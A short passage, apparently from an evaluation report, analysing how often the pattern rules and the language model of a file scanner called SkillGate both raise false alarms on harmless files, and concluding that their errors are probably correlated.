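When the rule sometimes fires on benign cases, the tester has to measure how often both detectors fire on the same one. SkillGate's patterns flagged 27.1% of the harmless files, and its language model alone flagged 1.8%. If these errors were independent, about 7 files would have triggered both, but the combined system averaged 17 false positives (own calculation). The patterns and the model therefore probably share some mistakes, although the comparison is rough because the model read whole files when it worked alone and only excerpts in the combined system.
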